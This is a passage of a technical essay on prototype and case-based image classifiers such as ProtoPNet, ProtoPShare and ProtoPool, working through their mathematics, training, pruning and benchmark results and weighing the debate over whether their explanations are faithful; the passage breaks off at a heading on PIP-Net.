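# Prototype and case-based neural networks and the dispute over their interpretability

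## Classifying by comparison with known cases

Prototype and case-based neural networks classify an input by how closely it resembles stored examples or parts of examples, called prototypes, and present those resemblances as the explanation for the label. Given a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, such a network might find that the head closely matches a sparrow's head from its training data, add this match to others, and output the species along with the matching pairs of image regions. Most research on these networks concerns images, and the best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*. Advocates say that the explanation is part of the computation and so shows how the network actually reached its decision. Critics answer that the network uses its own mathematical measure of similarity, which can rate two image regions as close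 even when they look nothing alike to a person.

### Reasoning from past cases

Case-based reasoning, which means deciding a new case by comparing it with known cases, is older than deep learning. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician who examines a patient, remembers another patient from two weeks before, and reuses that patient's diagnosis and treatment. They add that the resemblance should lie in important symptoms and not in, say, hair colour. Much of the argument over prototype networks concerns this condition. A physician can usually name the symptoms that prompted the comparison, but one cannot tell from a network's similarity score alone whether a bird's plumage or the background foliage produced it.

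Aamodt and Plaza describe a simple form of case-based classification, which gives a new case the class of the most similar past case. They do not consider this typical of case-based reasoning, which they say uses richly described cases and adapts old solutions to new circumstances. Prototype networks are closer to the simple form, because they use vectors (lists of numbers) tied to classes as their cases and do not adapt old solutions. Researchers in both traditions appeal to psychology. Aamodt and Plaza cite studies in which learners and experts solve problems by recalling earlier ones, and Chen and colleagues point to radiologists who compare a suspected tumour with prototypical tumour images.

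### From pixels to class probabilities

Nearest-neighbour methods that work on raw pixels tend to perform poorly, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) note in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*. Two photographs of the same bird can differ in thousands of pixels just because it turned its head. Prototype networks therefore start with a backbone, a network that turns the input into vectors better suited to comparison. For images, the backbone has usually been a convolutional network, a stack of layers in which each layer computes its values from small windows of the layer below. Researchers rarely train it from scratch and instead start with one that has already learned to classify ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs.

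In ProtoPNet the backbone takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and puts out a grid of 7 by 7 positions, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. Each of these 49 vectors is a latent patch, which the designers take to stand for one region of the image. The network compares vectors in this latent space by their squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. If vectors had only two numbers, a patch at (3, 1) would have a squared distance of 1 from a prototype at (2, 1) and of 25 from a prototype at (0, 5), so it would be much more similar to the first. Training adjusts the backbone until such distances help to separate the classes. Li and colleagues credit the accuracy of their network to this flexibility. Closeness therefore has no meaning fixed in advance, because training places patches close together when that helps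 the classifier.

It is tempting to read the grid as a map of the image. Divide 224 by 7, and each latent patch seems to correspond to a square 32 pixels wide. But the windows of successive layers overlap, and information spreads. The receptive field of a latent patch, meaning all the input pixels that can influence it, is usually much larger than that square. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width when the layers form a single chain:

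r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) × (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₗ₋₁)

Here kₗ is the width of the window in layer l, and sₗ is the stride, the number of positions the window moves at each step. Three layers with windows of width 3 and strides of 2 give 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 pixels. VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, has thirteen convolutions of width 3 and stride 1, with a pooling layer of width 2 and stride 2 after the second, fourth, seventh, tenth and thirteenth. Its sum is 212 pixels, nearly the full width of the image. A latent patch that a user takes for "the beak" can therefore carry information from the tail.

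*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that influence follows a bell curve and that the effective receptive field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one. The formula limits which parts of the image could have affected a score, but experiments on the particular network are needed to find which parts affected it to any important degree.

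The remaining steps are simple enough to check by hand. A prototype is a vector of the same length as a latent patch, so the network can compare it with all 49 patches. ProtoPNet converts each distance into a similarity score, high where the distance is small, and keeps the highest score as a measure of how strongly the prototype appears anywhere in the image. The full grid of scores, enlarged and laid over the photograph, makes the heatmap that tells the user where the match lies. A final layer multiplies each prototype's score by a weight for each class and adds up the products, which gives every class a total v. A function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities:

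probability of class k = exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Softmax converts totals of 4, 2 and 1 for three species into probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Because the probabilities always sum to one, a photograph of a teapot will also receive probabilities for the bird species, unless the design allows the network to abstain.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanations

A built-in explanation consists of quantities that the model uses to reach its decision, such as ProtoPNet's scores and weights. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training to approximate what the model does. One example is a saliency map, which shades the parts of an image that matter most to the output.

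Rudin (2018), who also co-developed ProtoPNet, argued against relying on post-hoc explanations in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Her main point concerns faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what determined the output. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. A post-hoc explanation must therefore differ from the model somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

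An explanation that closely matches a model's outputs may still rely on different features. If a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, and both correlate with race in the data, a rule that uses race could mimic the predictions fairly well and still misdescribe the computation. Rudin also objects that saliency maps do not show what the network does with the region they highlight. She shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look essentially the same.

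This is a good argument against trusting approximations, but it supports prototype networks less than it may seem to, because users can inspect only the last steps of their computation. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025), the feature extractor in these models is often a pretrained black box. A user can verify that an image patch scored high against a particular sparrow's head and how much that score added to the total for the species. But why the feature extractor gave the two regions similar vectors is as obscure as in any other deep network. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of part-prototype models, goes further. It says these models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because they learn their prototypes without supervision and nothing gives those prototypes a meaning that people can understand.

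### Whole examples and parts of examples

Before ProtoPNet, Li and colleagues built a network whose prototypes each represent a whole input. It labels a handwritten digit "3" because the digit lies near a prototypical 3. ProtoPNet is a part-prototype network, in which one prototype can match a bird's head and another its wing. Comparing two whole photographs of sparrows yields a single number that mixes pose, background and plumage. Comparing parts can separate these, provided that the prototypes do correspond to parts. It also takes many prototypes. Chen and colleagues gave ProtoPNet ten per class, or 2,000 for 200 species.

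In few-shot learning, where a system must learn a class from a handful of examples, "prototype" can also mean the average of several encoded examples. This average need not correspond to any real input or make sense as a picture. Li and colleagues distinguish their usage, in which a prototype is very close or identical to an actual training observation. Prototypes used to explain a network need this property because the user has to be able to look at them.

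### Birds and cars as the usual test

Researchers mostly test these networks on fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart subcategories such as bird species or car models. *Deep Learning for Fine-Grained Image Analysis* (2019) points out that, unlike in generic image classification, the differences between classes are small, while pose, scale and rotation make the differences within a class large.

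The standard dataset is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, about 60 for most species, and users now divide it roughly in half for training and testing. Paid online workers marked the position of 15 body parts in every image and recorded 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly has a certain colour. Even expert birdwatchers find some of the sparrows hard to tell apart. The dataset's original baseline identified the species in 10.3% of uncropped photographs, and a second baseline reached 17.3% when given the true part locations. By 2020, deep networks had reached almost 90% on birds, according to *End-to-end Learning of a Fisher Vector Encoding for Part Features* (2020), though methods for cars, aircraft and flowers already exceeded 95%.

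The other dataset regularly used for testing is Stanford Cars, which Krause, Stark and colleagues (2013) introduced in *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization*. It contains 16,185 photographs of car models. The original paper reports 197 classes, whereas the ProtoPNet paper and other later work report 196. *Collecting a Large-Scale Dataset of Fine-Grained Cars*, by Krause, Deng and colleagues, explains that car websites sometimes list cars that differ only in their engines as separate models, so the team merged classes whose example pictures were nearly identical.

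Part-prototypes suit such data well. All 200 bird species have the same basic parts, so an identification often depends on how one part looks, and people who know birds justify their identifications in much the same way. ProtoPNet does not need part annotations for training, but researchers can use them afterwards to check whether a supposed beak prototype actually lands on beaks. The good fit also makes CUB a favourable test. These networks are less useful when the evidence is the number of objects or the relation between them. Elhadri and colleagues list counting and relations between prototypes among the things that current designs do not handle.

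Another weakness of CUB is that, as its host Caltech warns, its images overlap with those in ImageNet. Backbones pretrained on ImageNet, including ProtoPNet's, may therefore have been trained on some of the test photographs. This could inflate accuracy figures, though it should matter less when researchers compare a prototype network with an ordinary classifier on the same backbone, since both would benefit. Researchers still test on CUB, and Lin (2026) evaluates a new prototype network on it in *Diverse by Design*.

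### The size of the field and its divisions

Elhadri and colleagues counted the research on part-prototypes by searching Semantic Scholar, an index of academic papers, for work from 2019 to 2025 that cites ProtoPNet. The query, dated 28 January 2026, returned 1,395 papers. They kept only those from 17 conferences and journals, excluded workshop papers and posters, and reviewed the rest by hand, which left 53. Of these, 42 concern images, four sequences and two text, with one paper each on graphs, sound, video, vision-language models and multimodal data. Forty-five present methods, five are surveys, and three are analyses. Three analyses is a small number for a field whose central claim is that people can understand its models, although method papers usually contain some evaluation too.

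The number of papers rose until 2023 and then fell in 2024 and 2025, but this is weak evidence of decline. Elhadri and colleagues note that four of the five surveys appeared in 2023, that Semantic Scholar's venue data contain errors, and that their search misses papers that do not cite ProtoPNet. They also say that hard problems and unclear directions may have slowed research. The choice of venues matters too, because none of the 17 is a medical journal. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) lists medical diagnosis among the applications of these networks, along with language and time series.

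Researchers hold several positions, and some hold more than one. Advocates of part-prototypes, including Chen and Rudin, argue that matching parts to known parts is close to how people explain a difficult identification. Others agree but want smaller explanations, because nobody can inspect 2,000 prototypes. They share prototypes between classes, prune them or arrange them in a decision tree. Supporters of decodable prototypes, such as Li and colleagues, add a network that turns a prototype vector back into an image so that users can see what the vector encodes. Some prefer to show the real training examples nearest to the input instead of learned prototypes. Sceptics doubt that any of these displays explains much as long as the similarity score doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced it.

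They part on these questions:

- Does closeness in latent space correspond to a resemblance that people would recognise?
- How much accuracy does a network lose by deciding through prototypes? Rudin calls the supposed necessity of such a trade-off a myth, while Elhadri and colleagues name uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons that practitioners still choose black boxes.
- Does the heatmap mark the pixels that produced the score, given that a receptive field can span nearly the whole image?
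- Can someone alter an image or a network so that the explanation misleads its reader?
- By what measure is one set of prototypes better than another? Elhadri and colleagues find no consensus.
- Do people who see the prototypes become better at telling the network's correct decisions from its mistakes?
- If a person notices that a prototype responds to the background, does removing it correct the model?

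## ProtoPNet and the case for prototypical parts

Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations would matter little in practice if only black boxes, models whose workings people cannot follow or may not see, were accurate. Much of her paper therefore argues that interpretable models can be accurate too. ProtoPNet is her main example for images, where this is hardest to show.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

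Rudin calls a model interpretable if its form obeys some constraint that makes it useful to people in a particular domain. She thinks no all-purpose definition is possible. For tables of facts about people, the constraint is often just the model's size. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest, draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin reports similar error rates for a model with three rules on data from Broward County, Florida. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

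She also argues that people who understand a model can often make it more accurate. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they found problems in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. Correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm would have.

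Rudin argues that an accurate interpretable model is likely to exist by appealing to the Rashomon set, which contains every model that comes close to the best accuracy on a dataset. Finite data often cannot single out one model, so this set may be large and varied, and a large, varied set probably contains some simple models. Rudin acknowledges that this is only a plausibility argument when she writes "if this theory holds", and it gives no method for finding the simple model. Her evidence also comes mostly from tables with meaningful columns. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there.

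Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the first rule more strictly, requiring the deployer to prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Searching for such a model and failing to find one would not be enough, since one might still exist.

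*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that intrinsically explainable algorithms cannot adequately model many interesting problems. It also cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology leads to the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. This conflicts with Rudin's rule less than it seems to, because her rule allows a black box wherever it performs better. The disagreement is about how often black boxes perform better, which only experiments can settle for images.

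*No silver bullet* argues that even decision trees need explaining. An explanation read directly off a tree may include many features that the decision did not need, so people must still compute one without them. The same complaint applies to a network that gives ten reasons for identifying a species when three would be enough.

### The explanation as the computation

Rudin looks to the way people justify identifications by pointing to parts, because limiting the number of pixels would not make an image classifier understandable. She adds that an explanation by parts is real only if the network actually uses those parts to decide. Chen and colleagues designed ProtoPNet to meet this condition, and Rudin says that its prototypes and weighted similarities "are the actual computations of the model".

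This claim is clearly right in one respect. The image can affect ProtoPNet's class totals only through the similarity scores, so anyone with the scores and the weights could reproduce the prediction with simple arithmetic. A user who removes one prototype can also work out exactly how each total will change, which they couldn't do from a saliency map.

Advocates still argue this way. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025) write that interpretability lets users verify a model's reasoning, and that prototypical-part models have become the dominant type for this purpose in computer vision. They presumably mean dominant among interpretable models, since Elhadri and colleagues report that part-prototype models are not yet widely adopted and often come second to black boxes.

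Chen and colleagues also distinguish ProtoPNet from attention models, which give some image regions more weight than others. An attention map shows where those regions are but not what they resemble. Researchers could search for the training patches that most strongly activate an attention model and call them prototypes, but the model would not use them to make decisions.

Some reviewers for NeurIPS 2019, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, were unconvinced at first. One asked whether the regions from attention models might be equally good. Another found the interpretation results "a bit weak" because the comparison with other methods used a single example, but raised the paper's score after Chen and colleagues replied. They did not try to measure interpretability, explaining that Broden, the existing dataset for measuring it, may lack the concepts that a bird classifier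 learns. So the architecture guarantees that the scores produce the decision, but the evidence that this process resembles human reasoning consists of selected pictures.

### From distances to a species

ProtoPNet's backbone is the convolutional part of a standard network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, with two layers added at the end. These layers transform the vector at each grid position separately, and the last of them puts every number between 0 and 1. The network then converts the squared distance d between a latent patch and a prototype into a similarity score:

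similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. Taking ε as 0.0001 for illustration gives these values:

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 6.81 |
| 0 | 9.21 |

The score is much more sensitive to differences between close matches than between distant ones. Reducing the squared distance from 10 to 1 adds only 0.6, whereas reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2. A few very close matches can therefore dominate a species' total. Chen and colleagues infer from a high score that the image contains a concept similar to the prototype's. That inference is open to dispute, since *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) reports that JPEG compression can drastically lower the scores between patches that people see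 as similar.

Max pooling keeps only each prototype's highest score. This discards the position of the match, so a head counts equally wherever it appears in the photograph. It also discards the number of matches, so a bird showing two matching wings gets no more credit than a bird showing one.

The paper works through a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker. Its head scores 6.499 against a prototypical head of that species, and its wing scores 4.392 against a prototypical wing. With ε at 0.0001, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.0014 and 0.012. Chen and colleagues print the three strongest matches, each multiplied by its weight in the last layer, for the correct species and for the red-cockaded woodpecker:

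| | Red-bellied woodpecker | Red-cockaded woodpecker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strongest match | 6.499 × 1.180 = 7.669 | 2.452 × 1.046 = 2.565 |
| Next | 4.392 × 1.127 = 4.950 | 2.125 × 1.091 = 2.318 |
| Next | 3.890 × 1.108 = 4.310 | 1.945 × 1.069 = 2.079 |
| Total, with the matches not shown | 32.736 | 16.886 |

The three visible matches for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929, about half of its total, so a user who reads only these rows misses the rest of the evidence. But 16.929 is already slightly more than the red-cockaded woodpecker's complete total, so the remaining matches were not needed to outscore that species. *No silver bullet* criticizes this kind of redundancy.

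One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the similarity scores relate meaningfully to the network's confidence. The scores completely determine the confidence through softmax. A gap of 15.85 points between the two woodpeckers gives odds of about 7.6 million to one, yet a single ProtoPNet misidentifies about one bird in five even on cropped photographs. I would therefore treat such odds as a ranking of species, not as a calibrated probability.

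### Training the latent space

Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together by gradient descent, then ties each prototype to a training image through prototype projection, and finally adjusts the last layer's weights. This sequence can be repeated.

During gradient descent, the network reduces the following quantity:

loss = CrsEnt + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

CrsEnt, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, averaged over the n training images. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms, which Chen and colleagues call the cluster cost and the separation cost:

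Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over all patches z of image i and all prototypes p of its own class

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − p‖², over all patches z of image i and all prototypes p of other classes

Suppose a woodpecker photograph's closest match with a woodpecker prototype has a squared distance of 0.2, and its closest match with any other species' prototype has a squared distance of 0.5. Before averaging, the photograph contributes 0.2 to the cluster cost and −0.5 to the separation cost. Training lowers both costs, so it brings the woodpecker match closer and pushes the other match away.

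The last layer's weights stay fixed throughout this stage. In the first round, each prototype has a weight of 1 to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. If part of the woodpecker photograph scores 4 against a sparrow prototype, this adds 4 to the sparrow's total and subtracts 2 from the woodpecker's. The cross-entropy rises, so training moves the two vectors apart. Chen and colleagues expect this to produce prototypes of features that are characteristic of one class and absent from the others.

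However, these costs constrain the prototypes only loosely. A photograph satisfies the cluster cost if one of its patches lies close to one prototype of its class. The ten prototypes of a species need not differ from each other, or match the bird at all. Foliage that appears behind many species makes a poor prototype, because it would also match photographs from the wrong classes. But open water that appears mainly behind one seabird could separate the classes as well as plumage does. Such a feature is called a confound, because it predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task.

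Rudin would argue that users can at least discover a confound in an interpretable model. She cites a network for chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable", which indicated the type of X-ray machine, and she thinks an interpretable model, or even a post-hoc explanation, would have exposed the problem. With ProtoPNet, discovering a confound depends on whether the displayed patch shows what the network responded to.

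### Projecting prototypes onto training images

After gradient descent, a prototype is a vector that need not correspond to any real photograph. Projection replaces it with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its own class:

p ← the patch z that minimises ‖z − p‖, over all patches of training images of p's class

CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, and each yields 49 latent patches, so a prototype has about 1,470 candidates. ProtoPNet replaces the prototype with the vector of the nearest patch, and the user can look at the photograph that patch came from. The earlier network by Li and colleagues needed a decoder to turn prototypes into pictures, and Chen and colleagues say that it fails to produce realistic images when trained on natural photographs. They add that the search for the nearest patch has the same computational complexity as an ordinary convolutional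 layer followed by average pooling.

Moving a prototype changes its scores, which could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove a theorem that limits the damage. Take an image that the network classified correctly before projection, and for each prototype let z be the image's nearest latent patch. The theorem assumes the following:

- The same patch z remains nearest after the prototype moves.
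- For some number δ between 0 and 1, each prototype of the correct class moves by at most √(1+δ) − 1 times its original distance from z, and that distance is at most √(1−δ).
- Each prototype of another class moves by at most θ times its original distance from z, minus √ε. Here θ is the smaller of √(1+δ) − 1 and 1 − 1/√(2−δ).
- Every class has the same number m of prototypes, with a weight of 1 to their own class and 0 to all others.

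Projection then lowers the correct class's total by at most Δ and raises any other class's total by at most Δ, where

Δ = m × log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

If the two highest totals are at least 2Δ apart, the prediction stays the same.

Chen and colleagues describe this as protection for images that the network classified correctly "with some confidence", but the required confidence is high. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is always greater than 2 and never exceeds 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class, the required gap lies between 13.9 (20 × log 2) and 16.2 (20 × log 2.25). After softmax, even the smaller gap means odds of more than a million to one between the top two classes. The gap of 15.85 in the woodpecker example would be enough for some values of δ but not for those near one half.

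The limits on movement are also tight. For any δ, a prototype of a wrong class may move by at most about a fifth of its distance from z. Because each limit is a fraction of the original distance, the prototypes closest to z may move the least, and these contribute the most points.

The guarantee assumes that the weights to other classes are 0, but in the first round of training they are −0.5. This matters less than it seems to, because when two species are compared, any prototype of a third species lowers both totals by the same amount. The gap between the two totals is exactly 1.5 times what it would be with weights of 0, so the guarantee still holds if the required gap grows by the same factor, to at least 20.8. Once the last layer has learned unequal weights, the guarantee no longer applies exactly.

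An image that fails these tests may still keep its label, because the theorem allows for a worst case in which every relevant prototype moves in the most harmful direction. Comparing accuracy before and after projection shows the actual loss, which may be much smaller. Still, seminar slides from appliedAI, a German organisation, go too far in claiming unconditionally that projection doesn't change accuracy. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a prototype keeps its meaning. A network could keep all its predictions while a prototype moved from a patch on the wing to one on the branch behind it.

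### Refitting the last layer

The adjustment of the last layer leaves the backbone and the prototypes alone and changes only the weights. It minimises

CrsEnt + λ × Σ |w|, where the sum covers only the weights between prototypes and classes other than their own

With the similarity scores fixed, this problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is worse than the best solution. The penalty pushes the weights that started at −0.5 towards zero. Chen and colleagues want the network to rely less on reasoning by elimination, in which it assigns a bird to one species because the bird contains a patch untypical of another. They report that this stage also improves accuracy.

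In the original paper, ProtoPNet's penalty on the last layer makes negative weights small but does not forbid them. It leaves the weights between prototypes and their own classes free, which is how the woodpecker's weights could grow from 1 to values such as 1.180. Summaries sometimes get this step wrong. Elhadri and colleagues, for instance, write that the design constrains the last layer's weights to be positive.

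Negative weights affect how a user should read an explanation, because they let a match subtract points from a species' total as well as add them. In ProtoPNet, each of the 200 bird species is also connected to the 1,990 prototypes of other species, and small negative weights on these connections can add up. If those weights averaged −0.001 and the similarity scores averaged 1, they would subtract about two points from the species' total. A table listing only the species' own ten prototypes would not show this. The full calculation would still be open to inspection, but few people would check all 2,000 products.

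Chen and colleagues compare ProtoPNet's last layer to a scoring sheet. To raise accuracy, they add the class totals of several ProtoPNets, and they argue that the result is still a scoring sheet, only longer. That is true, but three networks with ten prototypes per class have 6,000 prototypes in total, and the user must also keep track of three different latent spaces.

### Displaying and pruning prototypes

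To show what a prototype stands for, Chen and colleagues pass its source photograph through the trained network. They enlarge the 7 by 7 activation map to the size of the image and find the pixels with values at or above the 95th percentile. The smallest rectangle that encloses these pixels becomes the picture of the prototype. For a new photograph, the user sees a similar box around the best-matching region, next to the prototype and its score.

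An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so about 2,500 are in the top 5% and pass the threshold. If they form one compact square, the box is about 50 pixels wide. If they fall in two separate places, the box must also cover the space between them. Even a weak match produces a box, because some pixels are always in the top 5%. The size of the box depends on the percentile and the shape of the map, not on how much of the image influenced the score. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) goes further and argues that the prototypes in such networks localise to the entire image, contrary to what the displays suggest.

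To see what the prototypes had learned, Chen and colleagues looked up the image patches closest to some of them. For one prototype these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and for another they were yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. They report that the nearest patches generally share one concept and mostly come from the prototype's own class. When the nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, the prototype usually corresponds to background, and they can prune it automatically. By default, *ProtoPNet ICW1*, a third-party version of the code, checks a prototype's six nearest training patches and applies a threshold of three, so it presumably prunes the prototype if fewer than three come from its own class. The program then adjusts the last layer for another 100 iterations.

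This procedure needs no human labels, but it tests whether a prototype is specific to a class, not whether it lies on the bird. It would remove a prototype of leaves that occur behind many species, because the prototype's neighbours would come from several species. It would keep a prototype of water that occurs behind only one species, because all its neighbours would come from that species.

Pruning also shortens the explanation, though this was not its main purpose. One NeurIPS reviewer had asked why ProtoPNet used ten prototypes per class, and said that people probably look at fewer than ten regions when they identify something.

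## Smaller explanations: shared, pruned and tree-structured prototypes

Several later designs respond to the complaint that ProtoPNet has too many prototypes for anyone to read. It gives every species ten prototypes, whether or not the species has ten distinctive parts, and many of the prototypes show the same thing. In one example from Lin, six of a bird's ten prototypes show nearly identical wing patterns, while other parts of the bird have none. Elhadri and colleagues attribute this redundancy to the fixed number per class, because some parts distinguish a group of classes rather than a single class. Several sparrow species may have the same streaked brown wing, for instance, and ProtoPNet has to store it separately for each.

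### The whole model and the single decision

Explanation size can mean the number of prototypes in the whole model or the number used in one decision. An auditor checking that no prototype shows background has to look at every prototype in the model, while a birdwatcher who doubts one identification needs only the prototypes that led to it. A design can reduce one number without changing the other.

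ProtoPNet's last layer connects every prototype to every species, so *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) counts 2,000 local decisions for each photograph. A sparse last layer, in which most weights are zero, avoids this problem. *Beyond L₂* (2026) points out that the prototypes with a non-zero weight for the predicted species then give its exact score. But to show that no other species scored higher, an explanation also has to put an upper limit on the other species' scores.

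### Merging prototypes after training

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, start from a fully trained ProtoPNet and merge prototypes that respond to the same feature. The obvious way to find such duplicates is to look for vectors that lie close together. But ProtoPNet's training pushes the prototypes of different species apart, so two species' prototypes for the same pale belly may be far from each other in latent space. ProtoPShare compares the scores that the prototypes produce on the training images instead:

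similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σₓ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the highest score of prototype p anywhere in image x. If p scores 4, 1 and 3 on three photographs and q scores 4.1, 0.9 and 3.2, the squared differences add up to 0.06, and the similarity is the reciprocal of that sum, about 17. A prototype with scores of 1, 4 and 2 would have a similarity to p of about 0.05.

Each round of merging takes a fixed share of prototype pairs, such as the most similar 5%. From each pair, the program deletes one prototype, assigns the other to the deleted one's species as well, and adds the deleted prototype's weights to the remaining one's. It refits the last layer for 25 iterations before the next round. Merging fewer pairs per round preserves more accuracy. In one case, the method merged eighteen prototypes from seventeen species into a single prototype of a belly brighter than the wings.

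With ResNet-34 as the backbone, ProtoPShare reduced 2,000 bird prototypes to 400 and identified 74.7% of the test birds. A ProtoPNet trained from the start with 400 prototypes, two per species, reached 72.6%. The gap was much wider with DenseNet-121 and 1,000 prototypes, where ProtoPShare reached 74.7% and ProtoPNet 46.2%. Learning many prototypes and then merging them therefore seems to work better than learning a few.

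Merging also avoids a fault in ProtoPNet's pruning, which deletes prototypes whose nearest patches come from several species. Rymarczyk and colleagues examined the deleted prototypes and concluded that around 30% showed significant parts rather than background. A wing bar shared by two species can be deleted along with foliage, because the nearest patches for both come from more than one species. ProtoPShare can keep the wing bar prototype and use it for both species.

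The ProtoPShare paper adapts ProtoPNet's projection theorem to argue that merging prototypes preserves confident predictions. The theorem assumes that the merged prototypes lie close together in latent space, so it does not guarantee that predictions survive merges of matching prototypes that lie far apart. Finding such pairs is supposed to be ProtoPShare's main advantage.

Better evidence comes from a study in which 57 people each made five comparisons between two pairs of prototypes, one pair similar by ProtoPShare's measure and the other close together in latent space. Asked which pair was more consistent, they chose ProtoPShare's in 195 of 285 answers and the other in 61, and could not decide in 29. The result supports ProtoPShare's choice of which prototypes to merge, but the study did not test whether people understand the resulting explanations.

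### A shared pool with learned assignment

ProtoPShare can only start from a complete ProtoPNet. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, introduced ProtoPool, which learns shared prototypes from the beginning. It has one pool of 202 prototypes for all 200 bird species, and each species has ten slots to fill from the pool. At first, all the prototypes have an equal share of every slot, about 0.005 each. By the end of training, one prototype in each slot has a share close to 1.

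Simply picking the prototype with the largest share would block training, because gradient descent needs to know how a small change in the shares would affect the loss. ProtoPool uses a function called Gumbel-Softmax to approach a single choice gradually:

yᵢ = exp((qᵢ + ηᵢ) / τ) / Σₘ exp((qₘ + ηₘ) / τ)

Here qᵢ is the slot's learned value for prototype i, ηᵢ is random noise, and τ is the temperature. The noise allows different prototypes to get the largest share of a slot, and lowering the temperature increases that share. If three prototypes have noisy values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the first prototype's share is more than 99%.

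The same prototype could still fill all of a species' slots, so the loss penalizes overlap between slots. With a ResNet-50 backbone, ProtoPool identified 85.5% of the birds. Accuracy fell to 82.4% without the overlap penalty and to 80.3% with an ordinary softmax in place of Gumbel-Softmax. With both changes, it fell to 65.1% on birds and 30.8% on cars.

ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting a prototype's average score over the whole image from its highest score. In one of the paper's examples, a striped wing has a maximum of 6.10 and an average of 0.52, so its final score is 5.58. A prototype of open sky that scored 6 at nearly every position would have a final score near zero. This should discourage prototypes of uniform backgrounds, though a single branch behind the bird could still score highly.

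The subtraction hardly affected accuracy, but people rated the heatmaps higher with it. Forty online workers gave the features highlighted by ProtoPool's prototypes an average of 3.66 out of 5 for salience, compared with 2.85 without the subtraction. The workers saw a photograph with and without its heatmap, so a small bright spot may have looked salient even if it meant nothing to them.

With ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on birds. In the same comparison, ProtoPShare reached 74.7% with 400 prototypes and ProtoPNet 79.5% with 1,655. This suggests that merging prototypes after training lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, while learning a shared pool did not lower it. TesNet, a related design with 2,000 separate prototypes, reached 82.7% on the same backbone, so the claim of state-of-the-art accuracy in ProtoPool's abstract needs qualifying. ProtoPool reached 85.5%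 with a network pretrained on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, but the comparison includes no TesNet result for that network.

Projection can have little effect on accuracy in practice, even where the theoretical guarantee is weak. In the ProtoPool experiments, it lowered bird accuracy from 80.8% to 80.3% with ResNet-34 and raised it from 81.2% to 81.5% with ResNet-152.

ProtoPool thus has about a tenth of ProtoPNet's prototypes, but a species can still have ten of them, so the explanation of one decision need not be shorter. Sharing does make two species easier to compare. The paper shows prothonotary and Wilson's warblers with four shared prototypes, related to yellow feathers, and three specific to each species. If a shared prototype has equal weights for both species, it adds the same amount to both totals and cannot affect the choice between them. A user who wants to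 know why the network predicted one warbler rather than the other can then concentrate on the six that are not shared.

Rymarczyk and colleagues' figures on how many classes share each prototype are hard to reconcile. If each of the 196 car models filled its ten slots with different prototypes from the pool of 195, each prototype would serve about ten models on average. They report an average of 2.73, but also write that most prototypes are shared by five classes. Many slots may stay empty, because at test time the network discards any prototype whose share of a slot is 0.5 or less.

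### PIP-Net and the sparse scoring sheet

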